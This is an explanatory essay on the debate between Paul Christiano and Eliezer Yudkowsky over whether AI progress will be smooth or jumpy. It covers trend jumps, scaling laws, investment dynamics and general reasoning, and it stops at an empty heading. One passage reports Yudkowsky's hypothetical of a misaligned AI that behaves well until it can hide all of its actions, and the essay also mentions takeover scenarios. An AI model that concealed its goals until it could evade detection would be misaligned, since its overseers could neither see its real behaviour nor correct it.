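# Does AI progress get smoother or jumpier as investment grows? The disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

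## The disagreement and the terms it needs

People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how AI will improve as it nears and passes human ability, a debate known as "takeoff speeds". Takeoff is their word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The two best-known positions belong to the American researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both expect AI to become far more capable than people, think this could end very badly, and expect progress to be extremely fast by the end. But Christiano expects improvement to become steadier and more predictable as more money and researchers enter the field, while Yudkowsky expects that a modest technical change can still have a sudden, enormous effect, however much everyone is spending.

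Christiano starts from the observation that large sudden advances tend to happen in small or neglected fields, where a good team can get far ahead of everyone else because nobody has taken the easy gains yet. As the stakes rise, more people work on the problem and take those gains early, leaving many small improvements whose sum is fairly predictable. He therefore expects that before anyone builds an AI system that could transform the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that has already changed a great deal. In economic terms, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

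Yudkowsky claims that the size of a technical step is a poor guide to the size of its effect. A system may contain nearly all the ideas of its successor and still do almost nothing of importance, much as a pile of uranium just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction gives off little power. He expects general intelligence to have thresholds of this sort. He also doubts that heavy spending will smooth them away, partly because investors so often concentrate on approaches slightly different from the one that turns out to matter. He accepts that progress toward general intelligence could be gradual but says that nothing forces it to be. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked both men how long the passage from below-human to above-human AI might take, on a range from two hours to two years. As she read them, Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years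 likely, while Yudkowsky's answer was "who knows" across the whole range. A year of smooth progress would therefore match Christiano's prediction but be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, whose view also permits it.

The answer matters because it determines how much warning people would get. If Christiano is right, governments and companies will see weaker systems cause trouble first, and researchers can test their safety methods on those systems and apply what they learn to stronger ones. If Yudkowsky is right, things may look fairly ordinary until shortly before the decisive step, and researchers may not get a real test of their methods until it is too late to correct them.

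### How the debate came about

In 2000 Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he remains its best-known voice. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Christiano trained in theoretical computer science, worked at OpenAI on methods for training models from human feedback, and in 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In April 2024 the US government named him head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

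The argument began before Christiano joined it. In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry had, through many inventions that each made further inventions easier, over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought that the first human-level machines would be simulations of scanned human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much further than brain scanning, so Alexander thinks Hanson's version of the gradual position is probably less relevant now. Yudkowsky set out his own position at length in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He had found that historical analogies supported contradictory conclusions, and he wanted to reason directly about what causes intelligence to grow.

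Christiano argued for the gradual side in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He replies in turn to the arguments for a sudden takeoff, including the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the idea of a missing "secret sauce", and AI that improves itself. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky posted a running commentary on the essay in an online chatroom. Christiano joined him that evening, and they resumed the argument the following week. MIRI published these logs in November and December. The full series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, also has contributions from Cotra, Carl Shulman, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who worked on AI forecasting or safety at other organisations. MIRI dates the last exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, on near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence, to the period from 19 October to 27 November.

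MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw", and they are hard to read. Christiano and Yudkowsky often talk past each other and spend many pages failing to agree on a bet. But the lack of editing preserves what each man was and was not willing to predict at the time. Alexander's summary the next year brought the dispute to many more readers.

### Jumps and changes of slope

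An advance can only be sudden compared with some expectation. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, uses the past trend as that expectation in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). The group defines a "discontinuity", which this report calls a jump, as a single advance that puts a measure well above its past trend. The size of a jump is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. For instance, AI Impacts finds a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years in a long-running rating list of chess programs. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology generally.

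Suppose the best score on a machine translation test has risen 2 points a year for a decade and is now 60 out of 100. A laboratory then releases a program that scores 72. This is a six-year jump, because gaining those 12 points would have taken six years at the earlier rate. Afterwards, the best score may well go back to rising 2 points a year from its new level.

If there is no dramatic release, but researchers start to gain 5 points a year instead of 2 and keep up that pace, the result is a change of slope. This is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no sudden change in level.

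| Years from now | Old trend continues | Six-year jump, then old pace | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| 1 | 62 | 74 | 65 |
| 2 | 64 | 76 | 70 |
| 3 | 66 | 78 | 75 |
| 4 | 68 | 80 | 80 |

Both histories reach a score of 80 after four years. Someone who saw only the first and last scores could not tell them apart, and might mistake the change of slope for a jump. People living through the change of slope would have years of unusually large gains in which to notice it, while people living through the jump would see nothing unusual even the day before.

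Because jumps are counted in years of progress, the same improvement makes a bigger jump in a slower field. A fourfold gain is two years of progress where a measure doubles annually, and about twenty where it grows by 7 per cent a year. Drawing the trend also takes some judgement, as AI Impacts acknowledges. A straight line and an exponential curve can both fit the same ten points tolerably well but predict different values for the eleventh.

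AI Impacts deliberately excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to something, because there is no earlier progress to count and the jump comes out as infinitely many years of progress. The number of Xootr scooters in the world jumped this way on the first day of production, which is unremarkable. But some of Yudkowsky's favourite cases, such as the first powered aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, look rather similar. AI Impacts replies that an important new thing would also show up as a jump in some broader measure that people already had, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for any invention that has to prove useful in the existing economy before it does anything drastic. Whether advanced AI would have to do so is close to what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about, so the definition can't settle their disagreement by itself.

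### Continuous does not mean slow

People often call Christiano's position "slow takeoff", but the name is misleading because smooth progress can be fast. From here on, "smooth progress" means progress that stays close to what its past trend predicts, however steep that trend is.

Hyperbolic growth is the clearest case. Under ordinary exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows in proportion to itself, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and every doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, it grows in proportion to its square, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². The solution is *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), which goes to infinity at a finite date *T*, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one. After fifteen years the quantity is sixteen times its starting value, and all the remaining doublings would fall within the sixteenth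 year. Physical limits would stop the growth before the end of that year, but until then the curve has no jumps. A forecaster who had fitted an exponential to the early years would repeatedly see growth rise above the trend, even though a hyperbola would have fitted the whole curve.

Alexander later regretted using the phrase "slow takeoff". In an Astral Codex Ten post about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, he compared the gradual scenario to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still terrifying. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within a year after that.

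AI that improves AI could create a feedback loop in which each gain makes the next one easier. AI Impacts points out that this is not strictly a jump, since each step is only a little faster than the last. But if the loop ran fast enough, people would have trouble telling it from a jump.

Progress can look steep on a chart without being jumpy, and evidence that it is smooth is not evidence that it is safe. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that the basic reason to worry about AI, the difficulty of giving it the right goals, had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more useful. Yudkowsky was willing to imagine a world of many small innovations and dozens of well-funded competitors, and he thought that everyone would still die in it.

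### One history, two measures

Whether a history contains a jump also depends on what one plots. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which an AI's effective IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples every year, while people can observe it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about an improved test score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The two years are equal steps on a straight line if one plots effective IQ on a logarithmic scale, but a chart of anything the public cares about would stay flat for years and then jump.

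Both men can claim a history like that. Yudkowsky complained in the conversations that with hindsight one can always find some measure on which the past looks orderly, which doesn't help anyone forecast. Christiano's answer is to choose beforehand a measure that many people are trying hard to improve. Cotra illustrated this with early flight. The first aeroplane brought a sudden jump in height flown, which almost nobody was working on, but didn't reduce the cost of travel per mile, which mattered to a whole industry. Her example makes Christiano's claim easier to test but narrower. It leaves open whether anybody will have been tracking the quantity that decides the outcome with AI.

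### Units for measuring AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second perform a little under 10²⁵ in a hundred days. Researchers can often estimate training compute even for systems built years apart, so it serves as a common measure of effort.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. In a simple version, the error equals a fixed floor plus *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* come from the fit. If *b* were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11 per cent of the error above the floor. The law relates progress to compute, not to time. If a laboratory suddenly spends a hundred times more on compute than anyone before it, progress can therefore jump that year and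 still match the law's prediction. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a big break in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence against his view.

The state of the art is the best result anyone has achieved on a task so far. Christiano's claim is about the state of the art, where the leading groups have already made the easy improvements. He does not dispute that individual projects often improve suddenly when somebody fixes a fault or adopts a trick that competitors already use.

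Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit of a new method, so it measures new ideas and extra spending in the same unit. If a model trained the new way with 10²⁴ operations does as well as one trained the old way with 4 × 10²⁴, the gain is 4. Converting a gain into years of progress requires knowing the field's usual pace. If better methods and bigger budgets together have been worth a fourfold rise in compute each year, a gain of 4 is one year's progress and a gain of 64 is three years'. In the 2021 conversations, Christiano said that within a few years even a gain of about 4 from a single clever innovation would greatly surprise him. Yudkowsky expected larger gains to keep coming.

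## Christiano's case: crowded, well-funded fields advance in small steps

Christiano thinks about AI much as he would about aircraft or solar panels, and he expects little from any single innovation because of how he thinks research fields mature. For a crowded field to advance smoothly, its many small contributions must average out and its new methods must start as weak prototypes. AI must also attract heavy funding long before it can change the world, and a slightly worse version must be worth building first. These conditions are plausible, but some depend on facts about ideas that investment cannot change.

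### The large, easy gains go first

Suppose any competent team has a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a particular large improvement. A lone team would take twenty years on average, but if a hundred teams search independently, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is over 99 per cent. In a crowded field, then, large improvements that are easy to find are soon found. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano says he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than the research cost, though even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked out because it went well.

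Large improvements that are hard to find come sooner in a crowded field. If each team has a one in ten thousand chance of finding one in a given year, a hundred teams together have about a 1 per cent chance. Crowding also makes the discovery a smaller jump, because the rest of the field is improving faster and the same gain equals fewer years of progress. But this reasoning doesn't limit how large such an improvement can be.

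Christiano thinks such gains are uncommon. A reader of the published logs asked him about algorithms, where a new idea can cut the work dramatically. For instance, a simple way of sorting a list of *n* items takes about *n*² steps, while a better one takes about *n* log *n*. Christiano guessed that big jumps account for something like 10 per cent of the progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. He said researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. His guess deserves some weight because he trained in the subject, but he didn't base it on a count.

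### Why many contributions should average out

Suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent contributions, each with mean *m* and a standard deviation also equal to *m*. The total has mean *nm* and standard deviation √*n* × *m*, so its relative spread is 1/√*n*. With four contributions the spread is 50 per cent, and a field that expects 100 units of progress will often get 50 or 150. With 400 contributions the spread is 5 per cent, and the field will usually get between 95 and 105. The total is then easy to forecast, even though nobody can say which of the 400 contributions will work.

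Carl Shulman, who joined Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky in a later session, said that the technologies people have already explored, including past computer science, support this. He argued that with thousands or millions of people contributing, ideas have been spread out enough for the law of large numbers to hold as a first approximation.

The calculation assumes that no single contribution can be enormous. If sizes instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution with tail index 1.5, the chance of a contribution larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−1.5), so contributions four times as large are only eight times as rare. The mean is still finite, but the standard deviation is infinite, and the typical relative spread of the total shrinks only as *n*^(−1/3). The table starts both cases at 50 per cent to compare how fast the spread shrinks. The heavy-tailed rule is accurate only for large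 *n*, so the first rows are rough.

| Number of contributions | Relative spread, ordinary case | Relative spread, tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 16% | 23% |
| 400 | 5% | 11% |
| 4,000 | 1.6% | 5% |

A field with heavy tails needs 4,000 contributions to become as predictable as an ordinary field with 400. Its largest contribution also matters more. If sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has the standard deviation assumed above, the largest of 400 contributions supplies under 2 per cent of the year's progress. With a tail index of 1.5, it typically supplies about 6 per cent, and about one year in ten it supplies nearly a fifth. Below a tail index of 1, averaging no longer smooths progress, and the biggest idea supplies a substantial share of the total however many others there are. Predicting how smooth a field will be therefore requires some knowledge of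 how the sizes of ideas vary, as well as the number of researchers, which is why Christiano relies so heavily on the record of past technologies.

The smoothing also depends on the contributions being independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the relative spread never falls below about 32 per cent, even with millions of contributions. AI researchers use the same chips, read the same papers and tend to agree about which approach looks promising. Yudkowsky suspects that investors crowd onto approaches slightly different from the right one, and a mistake that a hundred companies share doesn't average out.

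Another reader of the logs suggested that the causation may run the other way, and that a field may be crowded because its progress comes in small steps. Many people can make a living finding small improvements when each one is profitable, but only a few can contribute when the next step is large and very difficult. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly, but investing more in a field that advances in large jumps wouldn't make its progress smoother.

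AI looks more exposed to this objection than most big industries. Christiano said in 2021 that no deep-learning laboratory was close to covering its costs, and that hope of future gains was driving the investment. A chip manufacturer that funds each small improvement from sales has shown that small improvements exist, whereas investment driven by hope of distant gains shows only that investors expect those gains to be large.

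### New methods arrive as weak prototypes

Even a large new idea need not produce a jump if its first version works badly. Cotra, summarising Christiano's view to him and colleagues, said roughly that new things first appear on a small scale and as poor prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. By the time they make a big difference to the world, people have put in much more research and money, as aircraft makers did over the following decades. Christiano thinks AI has already had its first flight, with something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning, and he compares the years since with the later history of aircraft. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight is still to come, when general intelligence appears.

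Christiano accepts that new methods overtake established ones, but he thinks they usually start out worse and improve faster, so people can see the change coming well in advance. In the made-up example below, an old method improves by 10 per cent a year, while a new one starts at a tenth of the old one's performance and doubles every year.

| Year | Old method | New method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
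| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 40 | 121 |
| 3 | 133 | 80 | 133 |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 161 | 320 | 320 |

The best available result changes slope around year four but never jumps, and anyone following both methods could have predicted by year two that they would cross. If the inventors had kept their work private until year five, everyone else would have seen a jump equal to about seven years of the old trend. Christiano accepts that large private projects can produce such surprises, but he thought they were becoming less common in AI.

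A critic replied that few people bother with a new technology while it is worse than the old one, so improvement could be very fast once it catches up and money moves to it. For example, the car had poor predecessors for a long time, but people who had invested in horses got no warning from them. Christiano answered that this describes small fields. In big ones, he said, people usually notice the new technology and spend heavily on it well before it catches up, and he gave solar power, digital computers and self-driving cars as examples.

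Christiano therefore thinks a jump depends mainly on whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a very big deal. He thought OpenAI's Codex, a program that writes code, had arrived somewhat before that point. When he and Yudkowsky discussed it in September 2021, Codex made an impressive demonstration but was not yet useful, and Christiano expected its value to grow steadily from a small base. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected in a later session that the quality of a first prototype depends mostly on the physics of the particular technology. The first aeroplane was feeble for reasons to do with engines and wings, and those reasons don't carry over to a first general intelligence. This objection seems right to me only as a warning about the next new method.

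Deep learning was already public when it was still weak, so the open question is whether another approach will replace it and be powerful from the start.

### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

The best-known part of Christiano's argument is that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one. In his 2018 essay, he adds that the weaker AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Astral Codex Ten treats the idea that the weaker AI will come first as partly common sense, since whoever can build a remarkable thing now could probably have built a less remarkable version a little earlier.

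Christiano argues that the prospect of profit would lead someone to build a weaker system first. If a company can raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise $5 billion for a system that could "merely radically transform the world", and to collect enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to whoever might have spent $2.5 billion before that. It also applies to military force, because a rival who spent less but started earlier could use a large military advantage to take the later project's assets. Christiano made a similar argument about speed, telling Yudkowsky that if some system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, and the earlier system would have got there first.

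Each step back requires that half the budget buy a system worth more than it costs. If the $5 billion system would earn only $100 million, no sensible investor would fund it, and the $10 billion system would arrive with nothing comparable before it. Investors also have to know in advance that the spending will pay off. In his commentary on the essay, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that a slightly worse AI may exist without having produced the exciting result that persuades a board to spend $100 million on a bigger version. The premise that a slightly worse AI comes first would then be true without making progress any smoother.

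Yudkowsky granted a mild version of the profit argument. He wrote that somebody might sell a superhuman translation program for six months beforehand and make a lot of money, but that everyone would still die. The desire for profit does make it likely that valuable systems will come before overwhelming ones. But Christiano needs the stronger claim that the systems just before the overwhelming ones will be nearly as powerful in their effects, and a company's wish for profit can't guarantee that.

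### Heavy funding, and when Christiano expects jumps anyway

In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected the total to reach trillions before AI could transform the world. The hope of future profits would drive most of this spending, and a shortage of skilled people would be the main limit on it. A newcomer would then find it very hard to get far ahead of an industry that had already invested trillions.

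As budgets grow, it also becomes harder to increase them suddenly. On 24 September Christiano said that spending a hundred times more than the previous project is easy when that means $1 million and harder when it means $100 million. When it means $10 billion, he said, it won't happen except on the most important tasks. General-purpose AI is presumably one of those tasks, so the exception would apply to it.

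Christiano's prediction always depended on how large a project was compared with all the work before it. He said that a group that is large relative to all previous work can make giant improvements, while a small group might get lucky or be much cleverer, but this becomes less likely as the field grows. He counted both AlexNet and the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, as big wins by comparatively small groups. He thought the transformer was the smaller win and expected later ones to keep shrinking, though he admitted that it improved translation more than his view would have predicted.

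Christiano expects a jump when a large laboratory enters a neglected field, as happened with the game of Go. Before 2015, individuals and small teams wrote the best Go programs. Then Google's DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power into AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In the session of 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to estimate the size of the jump. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by how often they beat one another. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's 2017 successor stood about 3,200 points above a program from 2012, or sixteen years of progress in about five. Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and some inflation in the ratings, he settled on about ten.

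AI Impacts estimates that jumps in technology start to be rare at roughly ten years of progress. The Go jump fits Christiano's rule because hardly anyone had been spending money on Go, but he gave this explanation afterward and said he shouldn't get much credit for it.

Spending could also jump across a whole industry, as it did in Go when DeepMind arrived. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his own view "gets more like your view" if people go from having spent $100 billion on research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. His case for smooth progress therefore requires spending that is already large and has not recently multiplied.

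### Would a great leap have to be a coincidence?

Bensinger asked why the history of ships and bridges should have any bearing on whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that reasons as well as a human scientist on modest hardware. Cotra replied that nobody was assuming a deep similarity between bridges and AI. People try hard to improve both, she said, and the historical cases show how often people trying to improve something find a single innovation that makes it much better.

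Shulman's version of the argument is about timing. He already expects progress to accelerate wildly once AI starts to improve AI hardware and software, even without a great discovery. To also expect a massive algorithmic leap, with no weaker predecessors, just as this acceleration begins is to add what he calls a "separate, additional miracle". Because such leaps are very rare, he considers the combination much less likely than the acceleration alone.

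Some invented numbers show why it matters whether the leap and the takeoff are separate events. Suppose leaps of the required size happen once in fifty years on average. If feedback from AI starts a takeoff independently of any leap, the chance that a leap falls within the same two years is about 4 per cent. But on Yudkowsky's view the leap may start the takeoff. If gradual progress would need another twenty years to start one, the chance that a leap comes first is about one in three. The one-in-three figure is too high, because most great leaps would be in something other than general intelligence. Still, the penalty for needing both events is far smaller when one causes the other. Shulman allows for a little of this. He said that AI is disproportionately likely to cross any given milestone during an unusually favourable stretch of progress, such as the move to neural networks running on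 graphics chips, but that most crossings will still happen at other times.

### What counts as a field?

Readers of the logs objected that the argument's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a "field", a problem that threatens the whole argument. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on aeroplanes, but a fair number were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. When a start-up beats a large company, a defender of Christiano can always say that nobody else was working on that exact problem. And if a small group produced a sudden takeoff using some unforeseen technology, the defender could say that the technology had not been a crowded field, even though AI was.

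Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in his follow-up comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Companies were already investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other medium-sized team with Google's computing power behind it was trying to build a similar system. He thinks important advances very often come from areas with too little investment for efforts to overlap. He wrote that Christiano can be right only if there is no secret path to general intelligence on which somebody could spend $1 billion before anyone else had spent $100 million.

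Christiano replies by defining a field by what people want done and including every method of doing it. It would surprise him if an obscure technology suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He agrees that this happens sometimes but thinks it accounts for a minority of progress. He also points out that such a technology could turn up in energy, rockets or semiconductors just as easily as in AI. If these upsets were common, the history of those fields would contain many of them.

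On this reading, investment in "better software" is irrelevant to Go, because hardly anyone was paying for better Go programs. Christiano and colleagues also discussed the atomic bomb, which he regards as close to the most extreme case in history. He first said it was no accident that the bomb came from a country outspending nearly everyone else on weapons. He then corrected himself, noting that the United States accounted for only about 35 per cent of world spending on munitions, and the bomb project for only a couple of per cent of total munitions spending. So even when the field is defined as weapons, which governments cared about enormously, a small part of the total effort produced the most sudden advance.

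Another reader proposed counting failed start-ups as well as successful ones. If start-ups as a group earned returns of 100 per cent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5 per cent, something would be badly wrong with Christiano's picture. If they earned 10 per cent, their occasional triumphs would look like ordinary rewards for risk. This is a good test of whether investors are overlooking large gains, but not of whether progress is smooth, because the average return can be ordinary even when a few start-ups make sudden, very large gains.

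Drawing the boundary around a valued task keeps the argument from being true by definition, provided somebody names the task beforehand. On 24 September, Christiano predicted how the dispute would go otherwise. Some system would do well at a task nobody had been tracking. He would say that it wasn't far above the trend if you ran the trend backwards, and Yudkowsky would say that Christiano couldn't make up a trend in retrospect. Christiano would answer that nobody had measured the task because it wasn't worth much, and they would be no closer to agreeing.

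## Yudkowsky's case: small technical steps can have sudden effects

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have forerunners, and he told Christiano that somebody will be able to identify them in hindsight however things turn out. But he disputes how much those forerunners will do. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he complains that Christiano's essay keeps appealing to an intuition that a design with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the impact. He thinks the history of technology often contradicts this intuition.

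### From technology to cognition to impact

Yudkowsky divides the path from a laboratory to the outside world into technology (the ideas, code and hardware in a system), cognition (what the system can work out) and impact (what changes in the world as a result). Steady progress in technology need not produce steady progress in cognition or impact.

Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo as an example of a small technical change producing a large gain in cognitive ability. Very little in AlphaGo was new, counting everything it used, including standard arithmetic and Google's specialised chips, yet its playing strength was far above the trend. A team with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs doesn't necessarily have 95 per cent of the ability, because the twentieth may be what makes the others work together.

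Yudkowsky argues that a system's surroundings can make its impact jump even when its cognition improves gradually. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if trials and approval still take months. He says a car that handles 99 per cent of road situations has almost no economic value. His most worrying case is an AI whose goals conflict with those of its operators. If it could hide only 95 per cent of its actions, it would do nothing wrong, because it would expect to be caught. Once it could hide everything, it would act on its own goals, and its operators would have seen only good behaviour until then.

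A hypothetical example shows how steep such effects can be. Suppose a job has twenty steps, a mistake in any step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If customers will pay only for a system that succeeds four times in five, sales stay at zero while the success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent. They begin abruptly just before it reaches 99. But customers have different requirements. A programmer who can check the output in a minute may pay for a system that succeeds one time in three, while an airline wouldn't accept one that fails one time in fifty. If these requirements vary widely enough, total revenue rises gradually even though each customer starts buying abruptly. Christiano expects roughly this when he predicts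 that AI's value will escalate across many industries. Yudkowsky's argument needs a threshold that matters far more than all the others, and the ability to escape human control is the obvious candidate.

He also asks where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These examples are weak evidence, since he chose famous successes in markets where the leader tends to take most of the business. He presents his sketches of how AI might take over only as possibilities in which Christiano's premise is true but the conclusion is false. They show that the conclusion doesn't follow automatically from the premise, but they don't show that a sudden effect is likely.

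Christiano said he had no strong view about systems "containing 90% of the technology". He claims that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive one, only more slowly or less well. The number of ideas the systems share is therefore not evidence against his claim, though a threshold in ability or in a system's surroundings still could be.

Christiano's main reply is that such leaps should already be visible in commerce. If a strange prototype can go from doing nothing to transforming the world, other prototypes should be going from no value to great value, and products worth $100 billion a year should be appearing suddenly. Yudkowsky answered that regulation and slow adoption would stop most of these products. He said the company that ends the world could probably use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before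 regulators approved it. Christiano said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to appear suddenly with a very profitable model, even if someone could appear suddenly with a fatal one.

That answer weakens the most convenient test, because revenue was their only general measure of whether people cared about a task. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as a coding assistant or an AI companion. Smooth growth in those products should therefore count against his view, but only slightly, since he also said that he would have no right to be very surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years.

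### Ordinary growth until the end

Christiano's essay describes a fast takeoff as one in which economic growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't expect this either. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He argues that world output is the sum of more small things than almost any other measure, and that goods pass through many stages of production, each of which can hold up the rest. Even a large improvement in one stage therefore barely changes the total. An AI that could build its own microscopic machinery wouldn't need to go through that economy.

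Yudkowsky is much less confident about the years before the end than about the end itself, and he told Christiano that he didn't think he knew a lot about them. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript from the week after he posted his commentary, he says his worldview "permits but does not mandate" strange, powerful systems a couple of years beforehand. It also permits AI at about the level of a chimpanzee, which wouldn't be worth much. He compares AI's course to a craft leaving the atmosphere. His models get "choppier for a time" as things start to go wrong, and the turbulence clears once systems are well above human ability.

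Yudkowsky doesn't forecast a jump in any particular year. When he asked Shulman what would persuade him that Yudkowsky was right, Shulman named huge kinks in the error curves for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The kinks would have to come from a single discovery with far more effect than the transformer, not just from extra spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but said he wasn't predicting them for the next three years in particular. He expected them to become more probable as the end approached.

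In Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said that the jumpiness Yudkowsky imagined in AI itself was what mattered. Cotra suggested in reply that the two men might not differ much about the technology. She recalled Yudkowsky's view that AI could pass from below to above human ability in two hours during runaway self-improvement, but might take a couple of years, as Christiano expected, if the process was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She thought a lot of the disagreement might be about how earlier systems affect the world. They then discussed how fast the first AI able to improve itself without help would do so, and Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

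Cotra's suggestion still explains a good deal of the disagreement. Two people could agree on every test score for the next five years and still disagree about whether the systems with those scores will have transformed the economy. Rohin Shah came to a similar conclusion and thought it left Christiano and Yudkowsky nothing to bet on, since they agreed about nearly everything up to the moment when Yudkowsky expects the underlying source of AI's impact to appear.

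### A core of general reasoning

For Yudkowsky, that underlying source is a compact set of abilities that works across almost every field. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip stone axes and outwit rivals, and those brains turned out to be able to design nuclear power stations. He concludes that there are ways "to eat whole swaths of domains at once". He thinks a system that finds one will not need separate breakthroughs in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Other systems may still do impressive things where they can practise against themselves or learn from enormous collections of data. In 2021 he put GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in this second group and described their generality as "weirdly shallow".

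Yudkowsky sketched what the missing system might contain: perception that can also support imagination, a library of concepts, memory for events and skills, and some ability to reflect on its own thinking. Unlike a brain, it could become 100 times larger if its owners added 100 times as many chips, and it could run some thoughts 10,000 times faster. It might then have more effective brainpower than its designers and use that to design something better. He didn't think enlarging existing models would be enough. He expected general intelligence to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four (Christiano and colleagues).

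Christiano's essay had already answered a version of this argument. If generality is so useful, developers will try to get it as early as they can, even in a system that is slow or expensive, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but didn't think it implied much extra time. A developer with an exciting result could give the same system 100 times more compute, and the argument gives no reason to expect the next five years to be uneventful. The first general AI might also start with very strong narrow skills. Early humans couldn't write code or do exact arithmetic when they began to reason generally, but a machine might do both superbly.

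A developer has more room to scale up a new method if its first success was cheap, because a small budget is far easier to multiply than a huge one. Christiano expected future experiments to cost nearly as much as anyone could afford, so no one could immediately scale up a new method tenfold. This is a good reply unless a cheap experiment makes the discovery first.

Christiano also doubted that GPT-3 lacked some "core of generality", and he expected its successors to reach human level smoothly, with modest changes along the way. Cotra asked Yudkowsky why the great innovation should lie in the future, when it might already have happened with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the procedure by which they learn from their errors. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for Christiano, who had predicted its success more narrowly than Yudkowsky had. Each general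 ability that a larger model gains without a new central idea is further evidence for Christiano's view. Such evidence can't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky also expected shallow methods to go a long way and never said exactly where they would stop.

The arrival of a core also might not show up on the usual charts. Yudkowsky said the decisive technology might bring no big gain on existing tasks at first, while scaling much faster on tasks that few people were testing. This makes his hypothesis harder to refute, but it also means he can't tell anyone how to detect the core in advance.

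### Secrets, and money spent on something else

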